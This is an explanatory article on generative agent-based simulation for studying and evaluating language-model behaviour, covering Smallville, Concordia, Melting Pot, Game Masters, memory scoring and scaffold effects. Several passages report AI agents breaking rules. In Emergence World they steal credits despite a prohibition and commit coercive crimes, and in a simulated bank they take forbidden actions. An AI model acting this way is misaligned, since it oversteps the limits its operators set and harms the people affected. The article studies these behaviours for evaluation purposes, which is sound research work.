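# Generative agent-based modelling and the evaluation of AI behaviour in simulated worlds

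## From test questions to simulated worlds

Generative agent-based modelling is a method of studying behaviour by placing language models in a simulated world and recording what happens. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The usual way to test one is to ask it a question, such as whether stealing is wrong, and mark the reply. In a simulation, the same model might instead generate the behaviour of a shop assistant who is short of the rent, has a key to the till, and will work beside the till's owner again tomorrow. The simulation treats whatever text the model produces next as the shop assistant's action, and the simulated day continues from there.

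The record of the test consists of one prompt, one answer and a mark. The record of the shop is longer. It starts with what the assistant can observe (an unpaid bill, an unattended till), followed by the action the model produced and its consequence, such as sixty pounds moving from the till to the assistant's pocket. The next morning, the owner counts the money and asks about it. The model now has to reply in a situation that its own earlier output helped to create, and it can admit the theft or lie. One complete execution of such a world, from starting state to end, is called a run. The log of a run is a sequence of observations, actions and consequences in which later entries depend on earlier ones.

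Much of what the public hears about progress in AI comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that different models take the same test. Some benchmarks involve tasks with many steps, such as repairing faults in real software in SWE-bench or operating websites in WebArena. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) still compare most evaluations of this sort to exams, because each sets a discrete task in a clean environment and returns a score within minutes or hours. They work for Emergence AI, which has its own simulation platform to promote, and they describe existing benchmarks as complementary to it. Their criticism is fair in that a benchmark's environment ends with the task, so no other agent has to deal with the consequences.

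Benchmarks mostly measure capability, or what a system can do when asked, whereas the shop tests propensity, or what a system tends to do when it has a choice. A model's ability to explain why theft is wrong does not show how often its shop assistant will empty the till, and a single run provides little evidence of that either. A low crime count can also mislead. In one of the worlds that Akkil and colleagues ran, ten agents committed hardly any crimes. But they also failed to coordinate, and all ten died (ran out of simulated energy) before the end, so the low count may owe as much to incompetence as to restraint.

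### From hand-written rules to language models

Simulated societies are much older than language models. An agent-based model simulates many individuals, now almost always on a computer, who each follow their own rules, to find out what their interactions produce. The economist Thomas Schelling worked through a famous early example by hand in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). He scattered two kinds of counter over a board of 208 squares, leaving about a third of the squares empty, and moved any counter with fewer than half its neighbours of its own kind to the nearest vacant square where at least half would be. When the moves stopped, the average share of like neighbours had risen from about half to four-fifths for one kind and five-sixths for the other, although the rule required only half. When he lowered the threshold to about one-third, the segregation was slight.

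Schelling's counters have one preference and one possible move, which makes the result easy to follow but leaves out nearly everything else about choosing where to live. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, describe the same limitation in later work, where modellers often treat agents as simple maximisers of reward and reduce the environment to a few variables, restricting the phenomena they can study. Makers of computer games ran into a related problem. Games such as *The Sims* use hand-written rules to produce passable social behaviour, but a character can do only what its script contains, and nobody can script every encounter in an open world.

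With reinforcement learning, researchers no longer had to write out the behaviour themselves. A program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more. This method produced superhuman StarCraft players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes Melting Pot, a suite of small multiplayer game worlds built at DeepMind, whose agents were also trained this way. In one of these worlds, players gather apples, and a patch never grows back once they strip it bare, so everyone has to leave the last apple in each patch.

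Melting Pot's lasting contribution is its method of composing tests. Leibo and colleagues built each test from a substrate (the map, objects and rules) and a background population (the other agents that the agents under test will meet). Agents could train on the substrate without limit, but they met the background population only in the test. Because each agent's behaviour is part of the other agents' environment, researchers can create a new test by changing the background population, without designing a new game. The first version had more than 80 test scenarios.

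Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to over 250 test scenarios in *Melting Pot 2.0* and gave a broader reason for wanting them. They objected that research on AI capabilities relied on "solipsistic" measures, such as scores for perception or cognition, which ignore interaction between agents. They argued that researchers who built small societies of learning agents could begin to examine the social consequences of a technology before anyone deployed it.

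In the first Melting Pot, however, a trained policy worked only in the substrate it was defined for, because the possible observations and actions could differ between substrates. Language models loosen this restriction because they can take a written description of almost any situation as input and produce a written description of almost any action.

In April 2023, *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) presented the best-known demonstration, a simulated town of 25 characters called Smallville. Each character was a generative agent, a language model wrapped in memory and prompting code so that its text output counts as action. The characters ran on the model behind ChatGPT, and each started with a one-paragraph description and had its own memory. The researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two days of game time, the characters spread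 the invitation, asked one another to the party as dates, and arrived at the right time. In a conventional game, a programmer would have had to script all this for every guest. The aim was believable human behaviour, and the researchers tested for it partly by asking the agents interview questions.

Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, followed in December of that year. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, where they proposed generative agent-based models as a successor to classic agent-based models. In a generative model, a language model produces the agents' behaviour and often the environment's responses. The environment is run by a Game Master, a role borrowed from tabletop games like Dungeons and Dragons, which decides the results of attempted actions and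 can keep track of things like money.

Later worlds ran longer. Project Sid, a 2024 simulation in the game Minecraft, lasted four hours of real time. Emergence World, which Akkil and colleagues reported in May 2026, ran worlds of ten agents each for fifteen days. One part of it closely resembles the opening example. The rules prohibited theft, but the platform gave the agents a tool for stealing one another's credits, and the researchers counted the successful thefts.

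### Two uses of the same machinery

A simulation full of language models can serve two purposes, and published results are easy to misread when the purpose is unclear. In one, the agents stand for people. For example, Concordia comes with a simulation of a small-town election in which one agent runs a smear campaign against a candidate for mayor. A political scientist would care about the outcome only to the extent that real voters might behave the same way. In the other, the AI system is the subject and only its surroundings are simulated. In their 2025 paper, Vezhnevets and colleagues call people with the first purpose Simulationists and people with the second Evaluationists. They add a third category, Dramatists, who want a good story. They adapted all three from a typology of role-playing gamers.

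The same observation can be a fault or a result, depending on the purpose of the simulation. Park and colleagues list overly formal speech and behaviour, which the agents inherited from the language model, among the most common errors in Smallville. It makes sense to correct this formality when modelling townspeople, but doing so in a study of the language model would remove evidence of how the model behaves.

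The shop assistant raises the same difficulty. If the simulated assistants stand for people, some should steal, at the rate real assistants do. If the study is about the model itself, the question is what it would do with access to real money, and the human rate is at most a point of comparison. The wording of the character description then matters a great deal, because a prompt that describes the assistant as dishonest invites theft, which may show only that the model can play a part. Emergence World assigned occupations and functions, such as engineer or conflict mediator, which at least do not imply criminal behaviour.

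Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that no single scenario can serve all these purposes equally well, even though one software library can support them. An evaluator needs balanced starting positions, identical conditions from run to run and an unambiguous score to compare systems fairly. But someone modelling a real town wants to include its actual inequalities, even those that make a fair contest impossible.

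Even when an evaluation is clearly of an AI system, it may test only part of that system. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference that applied Melting Pot's design to language-model agents. The agents faced unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar situations, from haggling to collective action by workers. Entrants submitted only the scaffold, which is the code that selects the model's input, stores its memories and turns its output into actions. The organisers set this limit to stop richer teams from winning with a more powerful model. The agents had moderate success in negotiation and did poorly where cooperation depended on persuasion or on enforcing norms.

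Emergence World did the opposite, keeping roles, rules and tools the same in every world and changing the underlying model. It therefore compares models inside one particular scaffold, while the contest compares scaffolds. Neither can be used to judge a model separately from the code that surrounds it.

A single run can also combine the two purposes. The 2023 paper by Vezhnevets and colleagues proposes testing real digital services, including AI assistants, on simulated users who have calendars, errands and preferences. If these users are more patient than real ones, or state their wishes more clearly, the assistant will look better than it is. An evaluation that places an AI system among simulated people therefore depends on how realistically those people are simulated.

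### How the questions change

Evaluators can ask different questions with a simulated world than with a test, and each new question has its own design requirements.

| Question in a test | Question in a simulated world | What the simulation has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Does it know the rule? | Does it keep the rule when keeping it is costly? | A rule, a working means of breaking it, and something to gain by doing so |
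| Is this answer harmful? | What state is the world in afterwards? | A record of money, votes, resources or survivors, before and after |
| How good is the model? | How does this model behave in this company, for this long? | Repeated runs with different partners and different lengths |

An evaluator can't learn anything from a broken rule without first excluding the possibility that the agent didn't know it. Akkil and colleagues put their prohibitions in the simulated world's constitution, in each agent's instructions, and in the tool descriptions, which agents saw when choosing a tool. An agent that stole had therefore at least been shown the rule against stealing.

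Evaluating an agent by its effects on the simulated world can reverse a judgement based on its words. For example, a harmfulness filter would not flag an agent's statement that it will pick the last two apples on a patch, but picking them destroys the patch permanently. A character who makes a terrifying threat and then goes home has changed no quantity in the simulation, although the threat may well change how other agents treat the character.

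A system's performance can also depend on the other agents around it. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer of self-driving cars that cannot know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers or most of the traffic. A score earned in one of these settings may not hold in the other. Similarly, Akkil and colleagues observed that language model agents behaved differently in a mixed population than in one where every agent ran on the same model.

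That observation makes any total for a whole world harder to interpret. Akkil and colleagues treat a high crime count under identical rules as evidence of a model's own propensity for coercion. But Schelling warned that individual motives usually cannot be inferred from aggregate patterns. In his model, a rule that half of each counter's neighbours be of its own kind produced neighbourhoods that were four-fifths alike. Ten copies of a slightly quarrelsome model could similarly produce a very violent town, as each reprisal prompts another. To tell a strong tendency from a weak one that the group has amplified, an evaluator has to test the same model with different neighbours.

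## How a model's answers become an agent's actions

A program describes a character and its circumstances to a language model and asks what the character does next. It then passes the answer to the simulation as an action, whereas in an ordinary chat the same answer would be a line in a story.

The answer depends heavily on what the description contains. Concordia builds the description around three questions that Vezhnevets and colleagues (2023) took from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. March and Olsen argue that people generally act as though they had asked what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what a person like that does in a situation like that. In the shop, the situation might be an unattended till, the person an honest employee with money trouble, and the action waiting to ask the owner for an advance on wages. Vezhnevets and colleagues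 hypothesize that a model trained on so much human writing can answer such questions realistically, provided the program also supplies the character's history.

### One step, from observation to action

An agent in Concordia gets from an observation to an action in five stages.

1. The Game Master, which runs the environment, sends the agent a sentence such as "The owner is counting the money in the till." The scaffold adds it to the agent's long-term memory, a growing collection of such sentences.
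2. The scaffold searches the memory for entries that bear on the present moment. It cannot pass on the whole collection, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window).
3. Components condense what the search returns. A component is a part of the scaffold that covers one aspect of the character, such as plans, finances or relationships. Most components put a question to the language model and keep the answer as a short statement.
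4. The scaffold joins the components' statements into one text and adds a final question about what the character does next.
5. The model's answer goes to the Game Master as an attempted action, and the Game Master decides what comes of it.

One action can therefore take several calls to the model, most of which produce nothing that another agent will ever see.

Vezhnevets and colleagues express the procedure in two equations. In their notation, $m_t$ is everything in the agent's memory at time $t$, $z^i_t$ is the current statement of component $i$, and $\mathbf{z}_t$ is all the components' statements together. The language model is $p$, which assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. The agent's action $a_t$ is

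$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(\mathbf{z}_t))$$

and each component then prepares its next statement by

$$z^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^i(\mathbf{z}_t, m_t)).$$

The function $f^a$ combines the components' statements into a prompt, in the simplest case by placing them one after another. The function $f^i$ produces the prompt for component $i$. The vertical bar means "given". The tilde means that the program draws one continuation according to the model's probabilities, so two runs from the same starting state can diverge at the first action.

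Memory appears in the equation for components but not in the equation for the action, so an agent's past can affect its next action only through a component. If no component of the shop assistant's scaffold retrieves or summarises debts, the overdue rent can stay in memory for the whole run without affecting anything.

Otherwise the equations have the same form, because in both cases the model is continuing a text. But the software sends the results to different places. The words "take the money" are a plan if a component stores them, but an attempted theft if the Game Master receives them. Some components do not need the model. For example, a component that tracks hunger can use ordinary code to count the calories a character has eaten. A designer can also update slow-changing components less often than the rest.

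### Which memories the model sees

Concordia borrowed its memory from Smallville, the simulated town of 25 characters. There, Park and colleagues gave every entry three scores.

Recency falls by half a per cent for each hour of game time since the scaffold last retrieved the entry, so after $n$ hours it is $0.995^n$. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the entry first goes into memory. In Park and colleagues' examples, cleaning a room gets a 2 and asking someone on a date gets an 8. Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the current situation. The scaffold converts both into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher for texts on similar subjects.

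The scaffold then rescales each kind of score, so that the highest value among the memories becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0, and adds them up:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{recency}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{importance}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{relevance}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

The weights $\alpha$ were all 1 in Smallville. The highest-scoring entries that fit into the context window go into the prompt.

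Suppose the owner asks about the missing money, and the shop assistant's memory holds only three entries. The entries and their raw scores are invented. Each cell gives the raw score, then the rescaled score.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took sixty pounds from the till | 14 | 0.932 → 0.79 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 2.79 |
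| The landlord wants the overdue rent | 72 | 0.697 → 0.00 | 7 → 0.86 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 1.36 |
| Ate toast for breakfast | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.00 |

The theft's recency, for example, is (0.932 − 0.697) ÷ (0.995 − 0.697), or 0.79. If the prompt has room for two memories, it will contain the theft and the rent, and the model can use them to write a confession that explains the motive. But if a designer raises the weight on recency from 1 to 1.5, breakfast scores 1.50 while the rent still scores 1.36, so breakfast replaces the rent in the prompt. The assistant may well give the owner a different answer, although the model is the same.

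*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, includes an exercise on this sensitivity. Students run a simulation with Smallville's framework and compare a standard memory with one biased towards negative events. The book warns that a small change in memory weighting, or a single word in a personality description, can fundamentally alter how an agent acts. Researchers still use similar designs. For instance, the agents in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) also have model-estimated importance scores and weighted retrieval.

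Retrieval errors can look like odd behaviour. When Park and colleagues asked the character Tom about the Valentine's Day party, he was unsure whether there was one, but he remembered that he had to discuss the election with the hostess at the party. The scaffold had retrieved his memory of that arrangement but not his memory of hearing about the party. The model can also fill gaps with its general knowledge, as when one character described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*.

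### Reflection, planning and a test from 2023

Smallville's agents made poor inferences when they had only raw observations to draw on. When a student called Klaus was asked whom he would most like to spend an hour with, he named Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. Park and colleagues therefore added reflection. Whenever the importance scores of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the scaffold shows the model the 100 latest memories and prompts it for three general questions that they could answer. The scaffold then retrieves memories for each question and prompts the model to draw conclusions and cite the memories that support them. It stores these conclusions in memory, where later reflections can build on them. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

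Planning keeps a character's actions consistent over time. If the scaffold only prompts the model at each moment for what Klaus would do now, he has lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one, because lunch is plausible at all three times. The scaffold therefore prompts for an outline of the day in five to eight parts, breaks it into hours and then into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes, and stores the plan in memory. At each step, it gives the model the latest observations and prompts it to decide whether the character should react to them or carry on. If the character reacts, the scaffold writes a new plan from that point.

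Park and colleagues tested whether these parts mattered by removing them one after another, a method called ablation. At the end of a two-day run, they interviewed agents about themselves, their memories and plans, and how they would react to events such as a burning breakfast. Each of 100 raters watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked five sets of answers, one from each condition, by how believable they were. Four sets came from the agent with different amounts of access to its memory. Crowdworkers wrote the fifth in character after watching the replay. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings using TrueSkill, a system designed for multiplayer games, in which a higher rating means that a condition tended to rank above the others.

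| Source of the answers | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agents with no access to memory. Park and colleagues also describe the gap between the best and worst agents as eight standard deviations. In a TrueSkill rating, the standard deviation measures uncertainty about the rating, and it shrinks as comparisons accumulate. It does not measure how much individual answers or raters vary.

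The test was important when it appeared, but it is limited evidence of how agents act. Raters judged what agents said in interviews, and all the reduced versions answered from memories that the full architecture had gathered. Park and colleagues think this made the differences look smaller than they were, since an agent without planning would have had different experiences over the two days. They also meant the comparison with crowdworkers only as a check on basic competence. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

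In later work, adding components to an agent's architecture does not always improve results. *AIvilization v0* (2026), which describes a large artificial society, reports an ablation that scored agents on what they achieved. In a production task with 80 agents for each version of the planner, agents with the full planner finished with the most valuable inventories, but those with a version that did not break objectives into smaller ones did slightly better on money and education. The studies do not contradict each other, because believability in an interview and success in a simulated economy are different measures. They suggest that a component's value depends on what the simulation is for.

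### Roles instead of rewards

Economists and AI researchers have usually modelled an agent as something that tries to maximise some quantity. For reinforcement learners, such as the agents in Melting Pot, that quantity is reward. The rational actor of economic theory compares the results of the available options and picks the best. March and Olsen call this way of deciding the logic of consequence and contrast it with a logic of appropriateness, in which people do what suits their role and the situation.

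Vezhnevets and colleagues describe Concordia's agents as acting on appropriateness. Neither equation has a term for a goal or a payoff, and the final question is what such a person does, which may not be what would serve that person best. A researcher changes a Concordia agent's behaviour by rewriting the account of who it is and what situation it is in, rather than by changing a reward as with a reinforcement learner. An agent can still look like a maximiser, for example if the researcher prompts the model to simulate an economist.

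This claim is about the scaffold and may not hold for the model inside it. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models before releasing them, and training can affect how an agent behaves. Park and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had made Smallville's characters too cooperative. Isabella, who was planning the Valentine's Day party, received suggestions for a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. Neither suited her character, but she rarely said no.

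Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, tried to simulate one small economy with both reinforcement learners and Concordia agents. Six agents, three experts and three novices, trade wood, stone and iron, build houses from them, and can sell either the houses or the skill of building them. For the reinforcement learners, Dizaji set a numerical skill threshold below which an agent cannot build, so novices have a reason to buy skill first. The Concordia agents get much of the same information in prose, including that Charlie, Dorothy and Jim are not very good at building houses.

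Dizaji then compared three forms of government. In the "Full-Libertarian" system, each agent decides which resource its taxes support; in the "Full-Utilitarian" system, a central planner decides for everyone; and in the intermediate system, the planner follows a vote. When they could vote, the reinforcement learners built the most houses relative to the number they traded. The Concordia agents appeared to build more under the Full-Utilitarian system if the Game Master's aim was equality, and more under the Full-Libertarian system if its aim was productivity.

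The study cannot establish that the contrast between roles and rewards caused this disagreement. Dizaji ran each setting only once and acknowledges that 5,000 training steps were not enough to guarantee that the reinforcement learners had settled into stable behaviour. The main results also use different measures, with ratios for the reinforcement learners and activity over time for the Concordia agents. The study does show that researchers can build roughly the same world in both ways, and that they should not assume the results will agree.

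*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tests more directly whether agents follow their role or their reward. In its game, an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen each choose once between an environmentally friendly action and its opposite. The researchers varied whether the agents received a persona (a description of the character's identity and motives) and whether they saw a full table of payoffs. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs made pollution a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. Agents that chose only by payoff should have reached this equilibrium easily.

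Agents with personas almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when shown the payoffs. When the researchers removed the personas and showed the payoffs, Qwen2.5-32B reached it in 90% of runs and Qwen2.5-7B in 65%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did not reach it under any condition.

The result fits the idea that a role can outweigh a payoff, but agents without a persona were told to act strategically. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of prompt and does not show how a model behaves with no framing. Removing the persona also did not make Qwen2.5-32B reliably maximise its payoff. In the 41 scenarios where the green outcome was the equilibrium, it reached that outcome in 96% of runs with neither a persona nor a payoff table, but adding the table reduced this to 17%. Perhaps the table prompted selfish choices without any calculation of which choice had the highest payoff. The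 models are also small by current standards, and the experiment involved a single decision with no memory of earlier rounds.

### Model, scaffold and character

If a persona or a memory weight can change what an agent does, then the behaviour in a log results from the model, scaffold and persona together. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of AI agents on medical tasks, defines an agent as a pair $(m, h)$, where $m$ is the model and $h$ is the harness, another word for scaffold. In a simulation, the persona is part of the input that the harness gives the model.

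Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, show how much a few scaffold components can matter. They used Concordia with GPT-4o throughout and changed only the scaffold. In their first experiment, an agent watches a player keep ten dollars that he could have shared. The agent can then pay two dollars to reduce the player's winnings by six.

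Without personas, every GPT-4o agent paid to punish selfishness. Cross and colleagues then added personas and a "theory of mind" component, in which the model considers what kind of person the other player is and how that player might respond. With these additions, 65% of agents punished when others would learn of it and 49% when the decision was private. The measured rate of punishment for the same model in the same game therefore depended on how the agent was built and whether its decision was public.

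In the next stage, another agent decides how much money to entrust to the one that had the chance to punish. Agents with personas but no theory of mind component sent about 48% of their money whether or not the recipient had punished. Agents that also had the component sent 50% to recipients that had punished and 41% to those that had not. GPT-4o could evidently treat punishment as a sign of trustworthiness, but its agents did so only when the scaffold prompted them to think about the other player.

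Another experiment reintroduced reward maximisation through the prompt. Groups of four repeatedly decided how much to pay into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and shared out equally. Human players of such games tend to contribute less over time. Contributions from agents with personas and theory of mind did not decline until Cross and colleagues added a component that prompts the model for the best strategy to maximise long-term earnings. With a component that prompts the model about feelings, contributions rose in every version of the game. The researchers were looking for the scaffold that best reproduced human results, which is sensible if the agents represent people. But matching human results does not show which scaffold reveals GPT-4o's own tendencies, and no scaffold is obviously neutral in that respect.

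In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) asked a similar question about AI systems doing a job rather than imitating people. Four models served customers of a simulated bank under rules adapted from EU law. The bank itself never stopped a forbidden action, and Huyut scored compliance from the actions and messages in the log. Each model worked in five harnesses, including one with a fixed sequence of checks, one that let the agent choose its tools freely, and one in which it had to search for the rules. In another, a second copy of the model reviewed each action before it took effect and could block it.

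Averaged over the four models, the harness made little difference, and the share of cases handled correctly stayed between 87% and 92%. Qwen3.8-flash-next varied more. It handled 94% of cases correctly with a reviewer but 82% when it had to search for the rules, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash stayed within two percentage points across all five harnesses. The test of whether harness effects differ between models fell just short of the conventional significance threshold (p = 0.07), so this difference needs confirmation.

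Some failures persisted whatever scaffold the model ran in. Agents often miscounted the 14 days in which a customer may withdraw from a loan, and the reviewer did not help, probably because it made the same mistake. A scaffold can show a model the right rule at the right time, but a reviewer that runs on the same model is likely to share its weaknesses.

Some studies find that the scaffold has little effect. Huyut cites a pre-registered study of six models in which the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety scores. That study used question-and-answer benchmarks, where the scaffold has few actions to manage. But Huyut also cites a test of coding agents, which do act, where the rate of harmful violations was nearly identical in three frameworks. The size of the effect seems to depend on the model and the task, so an evaluator cannot assume it will be small.

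The gaps can be larger on measures of capability. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office-style tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 92% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code and 70% of the time in OpenAI's Codex, while GLM-5.1's success rate changed by less than one point between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects similar cases, including a fall from 68% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when a general-purpose scaffold replaced one designed for software work. These comparisons show that the scaffold matters but not which part of it does, because competing products differ in many ways at once. Changing one component at a time, as Cross and colleagues did, is more informative. Evaluators can also use statistical methods to separate the effects of model and scaffold if they have run enough combinations of the two.

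Personas raise the same problem, and there are endless ways to word them. Manoranjan and Gaikwad wrote seven versions of the personas for each scenario and found that they led to more than two different outcomes on average, even though the payoffs stayed the same. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) tested personas in a repeated game in which each player chooses to share a prize or try to take all of it. Analytical personas were more likely to exploit their partner, and prosocial or principled ones cooperated most consistently. Behaviour also depended on the model. Phi4 and a small Ministral model were cooperative throughout, while two Gemma models played more varied strategies.

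The persona may matter less than the story around it. *Consistent but Biased* (2026), a study of personas in medical decisions by groups of agents, cites earlier research in which the narrative framing of a task explained several times more of the variation in behaviour than the assigned persona did. In that research, persona effects carried over from one story to another only when the words of the description corresponded to actions. Describing the shop assistant as someone who "returns money that is not his" might therefore change his conduct more than calling him "conscientious", and a study that varies only the adjectives could miss most of what drives the result.

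A character also changes during a run, as memories accumulate. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to a society of fifty others, and it scored very differently from them on personality tests. When the researchers swapped its memories with those of an ordinary agent but left both personas unchanged, both agents scored between the ordinary group and the original authoritarian. Two agents with the same model, scaffold and persona can therefore behave differently because they have been through different events, so a fair comparison has to start them from the same memories.

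## How the simulated world responds

When the shop assistant's scaffold sends "take the money" to the simulation, it submits only an attempt. The till could be locked, the owner could be watching, or the drawer could hold forty pounds instead of sixty. The simulation has to determine these details before the assistant's next turn, and the result can affect the rest of the log as much as the assistant's choice does. In Concordia, the Game Master does this.

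### The Game Master's four questions

Vezhnevets and colleagues list four questions that the Game Master has to answer to process an action.

1. What is the state of the world?
2. Given that state, what event results from the agent's attempt?
3. What does each agent observe of the event?
4. How does the event affect the grounded variables?

A grounded variable is a quantity, such as money or votes, that the simulation tracks explicitly, so agents cannot change it just by saying so. Researchers choose these variables for each experiment. A simulated election needs to track votes, for example, while a simulated lobster fishery might need to track the size of the remaining stock.

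The Game Master has the same structure as an agent, with a memory and a set of components, but its components describe the world instead of a character. One might state where everyone is, and another who owns what. The Game Master combines these statements with the attempted action, and the language model writes an event statement, which becomes the simulation's official account of what happened. In the notation used for agents, the event $e_t$ is

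$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the attempted action, $\mathbf{z}_t$ now stands for the statements of the Game Master's components, and $f^e$ turns those statements into a prompt. The Game Master stores the event in its memory and updates its components. It then produces the observation for agent $i$:

$$\mathbf{o}^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^o(\mathbf{z}_{t+1})).$$

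The event depends on the world before the action, and the observation depends on the world after it. The second equation has no term for the event, so an agent can learn of an event only through components that have recorded it. Suppose the assistant pockets the money while the owner is in the stockroom. If a component tracks locations, the Game Master can infer that the owner saw nothing and send the owner no observation. Without that component, the model may describe the owner as present, and the test would then measure what the assistant does when caught instead of whether it confesses.

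Ordinary code can handle the fourth question. For each grounded variable, a component stores the value in Python, updates it after relevant events, and puts it into words for the Game Master's next prompt. Components can run code when the attempted action arrives and again after the model has written the event statement, so a component can check a payment first and record it afterwards. Components can also contain established scientific models. In a fishing village, an equation from biology could govern the fish stock while the language model writes the villagers' conversations. The main Game Master can also hand over to a second one with a faster clock, which plays out a fishing trip in detail and returns its memories to the first.

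### A purchase with too little money

In an invented example, a character called Mara has three coins and wants a lantern that costs five. Her model outputs "Mara pays the shopkeeper five coins and takes the lantern."

| Stage | Game Master with a tracked balance | Game Master that only narrates |
|---|---|---|
| State before | The code holds a balance of 3 and a price of 5 | A sentence somewhere in memory mentions three coins |
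| Check | 5 is more than 3, so the payment is invalid | None |
| Event | Mara tries to pay but is two coins short | The shopkeeper takes five coins and hands over the lantern |
| Mara's observation | She cannot afford the lantern | She has the lantern |
| State after | 3 coins, no lantern | A lantern and no definite number of coins |

The right-hand column shows only one possible outcome. If the sentence about the three coins reaches the prompt, the model may well write that Mara cannot pay, but nothing guarantees this. A mistake would persist, because the event statement goes into memory and later prompts draw on it. If the model wrote that Mara bought the lantern, she could sell it the next day for five coins that she never earned.

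Code that tracks a balance does not prevent overspending unless it also checks that the buyer has enough money. A component that only subtracts would leave Mara with the lantern and minus two coins. Something also has to convert the sentence about the payment into a subtraction of five. If a language model does this incorrectly, the code will store the wrong number. Concordia lets the Game Master request a number or a choice from a list instead of free text, which makes such errors less likely.

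### Code, a narrator or both

In a coded world such as Melting Pot's apple orchards, programmers write all the rules in advance. Researchers can inspect the rules and ensure that the same action in the same state always produces the same result. However, writing the rules takes labour, and the world can respond only to actions the programmers foresaw. Such worlds typically fail by rejecting a sensible action. For example, ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, uses the command "move" for placing an object somewhere, and "put" has no effect. An agent may therefore score low partly because of its choice of words.

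A language model that writes the world's responses can respond to "put", an apology to the shop's owner, or almost anything else an agent might try. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, gives two more reasons to use generated worlds. They can imitate systems that researchers cannot run, such as private company software, and researchers can set up rare conditions by describing them. In one example, an instruction specifies a computer with only two gigabytes of free disk space, so that a software installation has to fail halfway through.

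Each response in a generated world requires at least one call to a model, and the response can be wrong in several ways. The model can lose track of the state. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file and later tries to open it. The deletion may produce no visible output, so a model that works from the transcript has to infer that the file is gone and keep track of this for many turns. The model can also allow impossible events, as with Mara's lantern, or let doubtful plans succeed because success makes a plausible next sentence.

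Hybrid worlds put some things in code and leave the rest to the model. In Concordia, a designer can let the model decide nearly everything or keep it close to coded rules. The designer has to decide in advance which quantities matter, and anything left out of the code is only as reliable as the model's narration. If the code tracks Mara's coins but not her possessions, she may be able to sell the same lantern twice. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys simulated environments and describes a similar trade-off between the reliability of code and the ease of generating new worlds with a model. It lists combining the two as a direction for future research, although Concordia has offered a way to do so since 2023.

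### Different kinds of Game Master

In the 2023 paper, the Game Master is a special agent with its own program. In the 2025 version of Concordia, a Game Master and a character are both named containers for components, and a designer can build either by choosing components from a library. Vezhnevets and colleagues use this design to fit the Game Master to the purpose of a simulation.

Someone writing a story can configure the Game Master as a director that tells the antagonist about the third act in advance but not the protagonist. Such a Game Master might let Mara have the lantern because that serves the plot, but an evaluator would have to count the same outcome as an error. Reports on a simulation should therefore describe the Game Master as fully as the agents, since readers can't work out how it determined events just from knowing that the simulation used Concordia.

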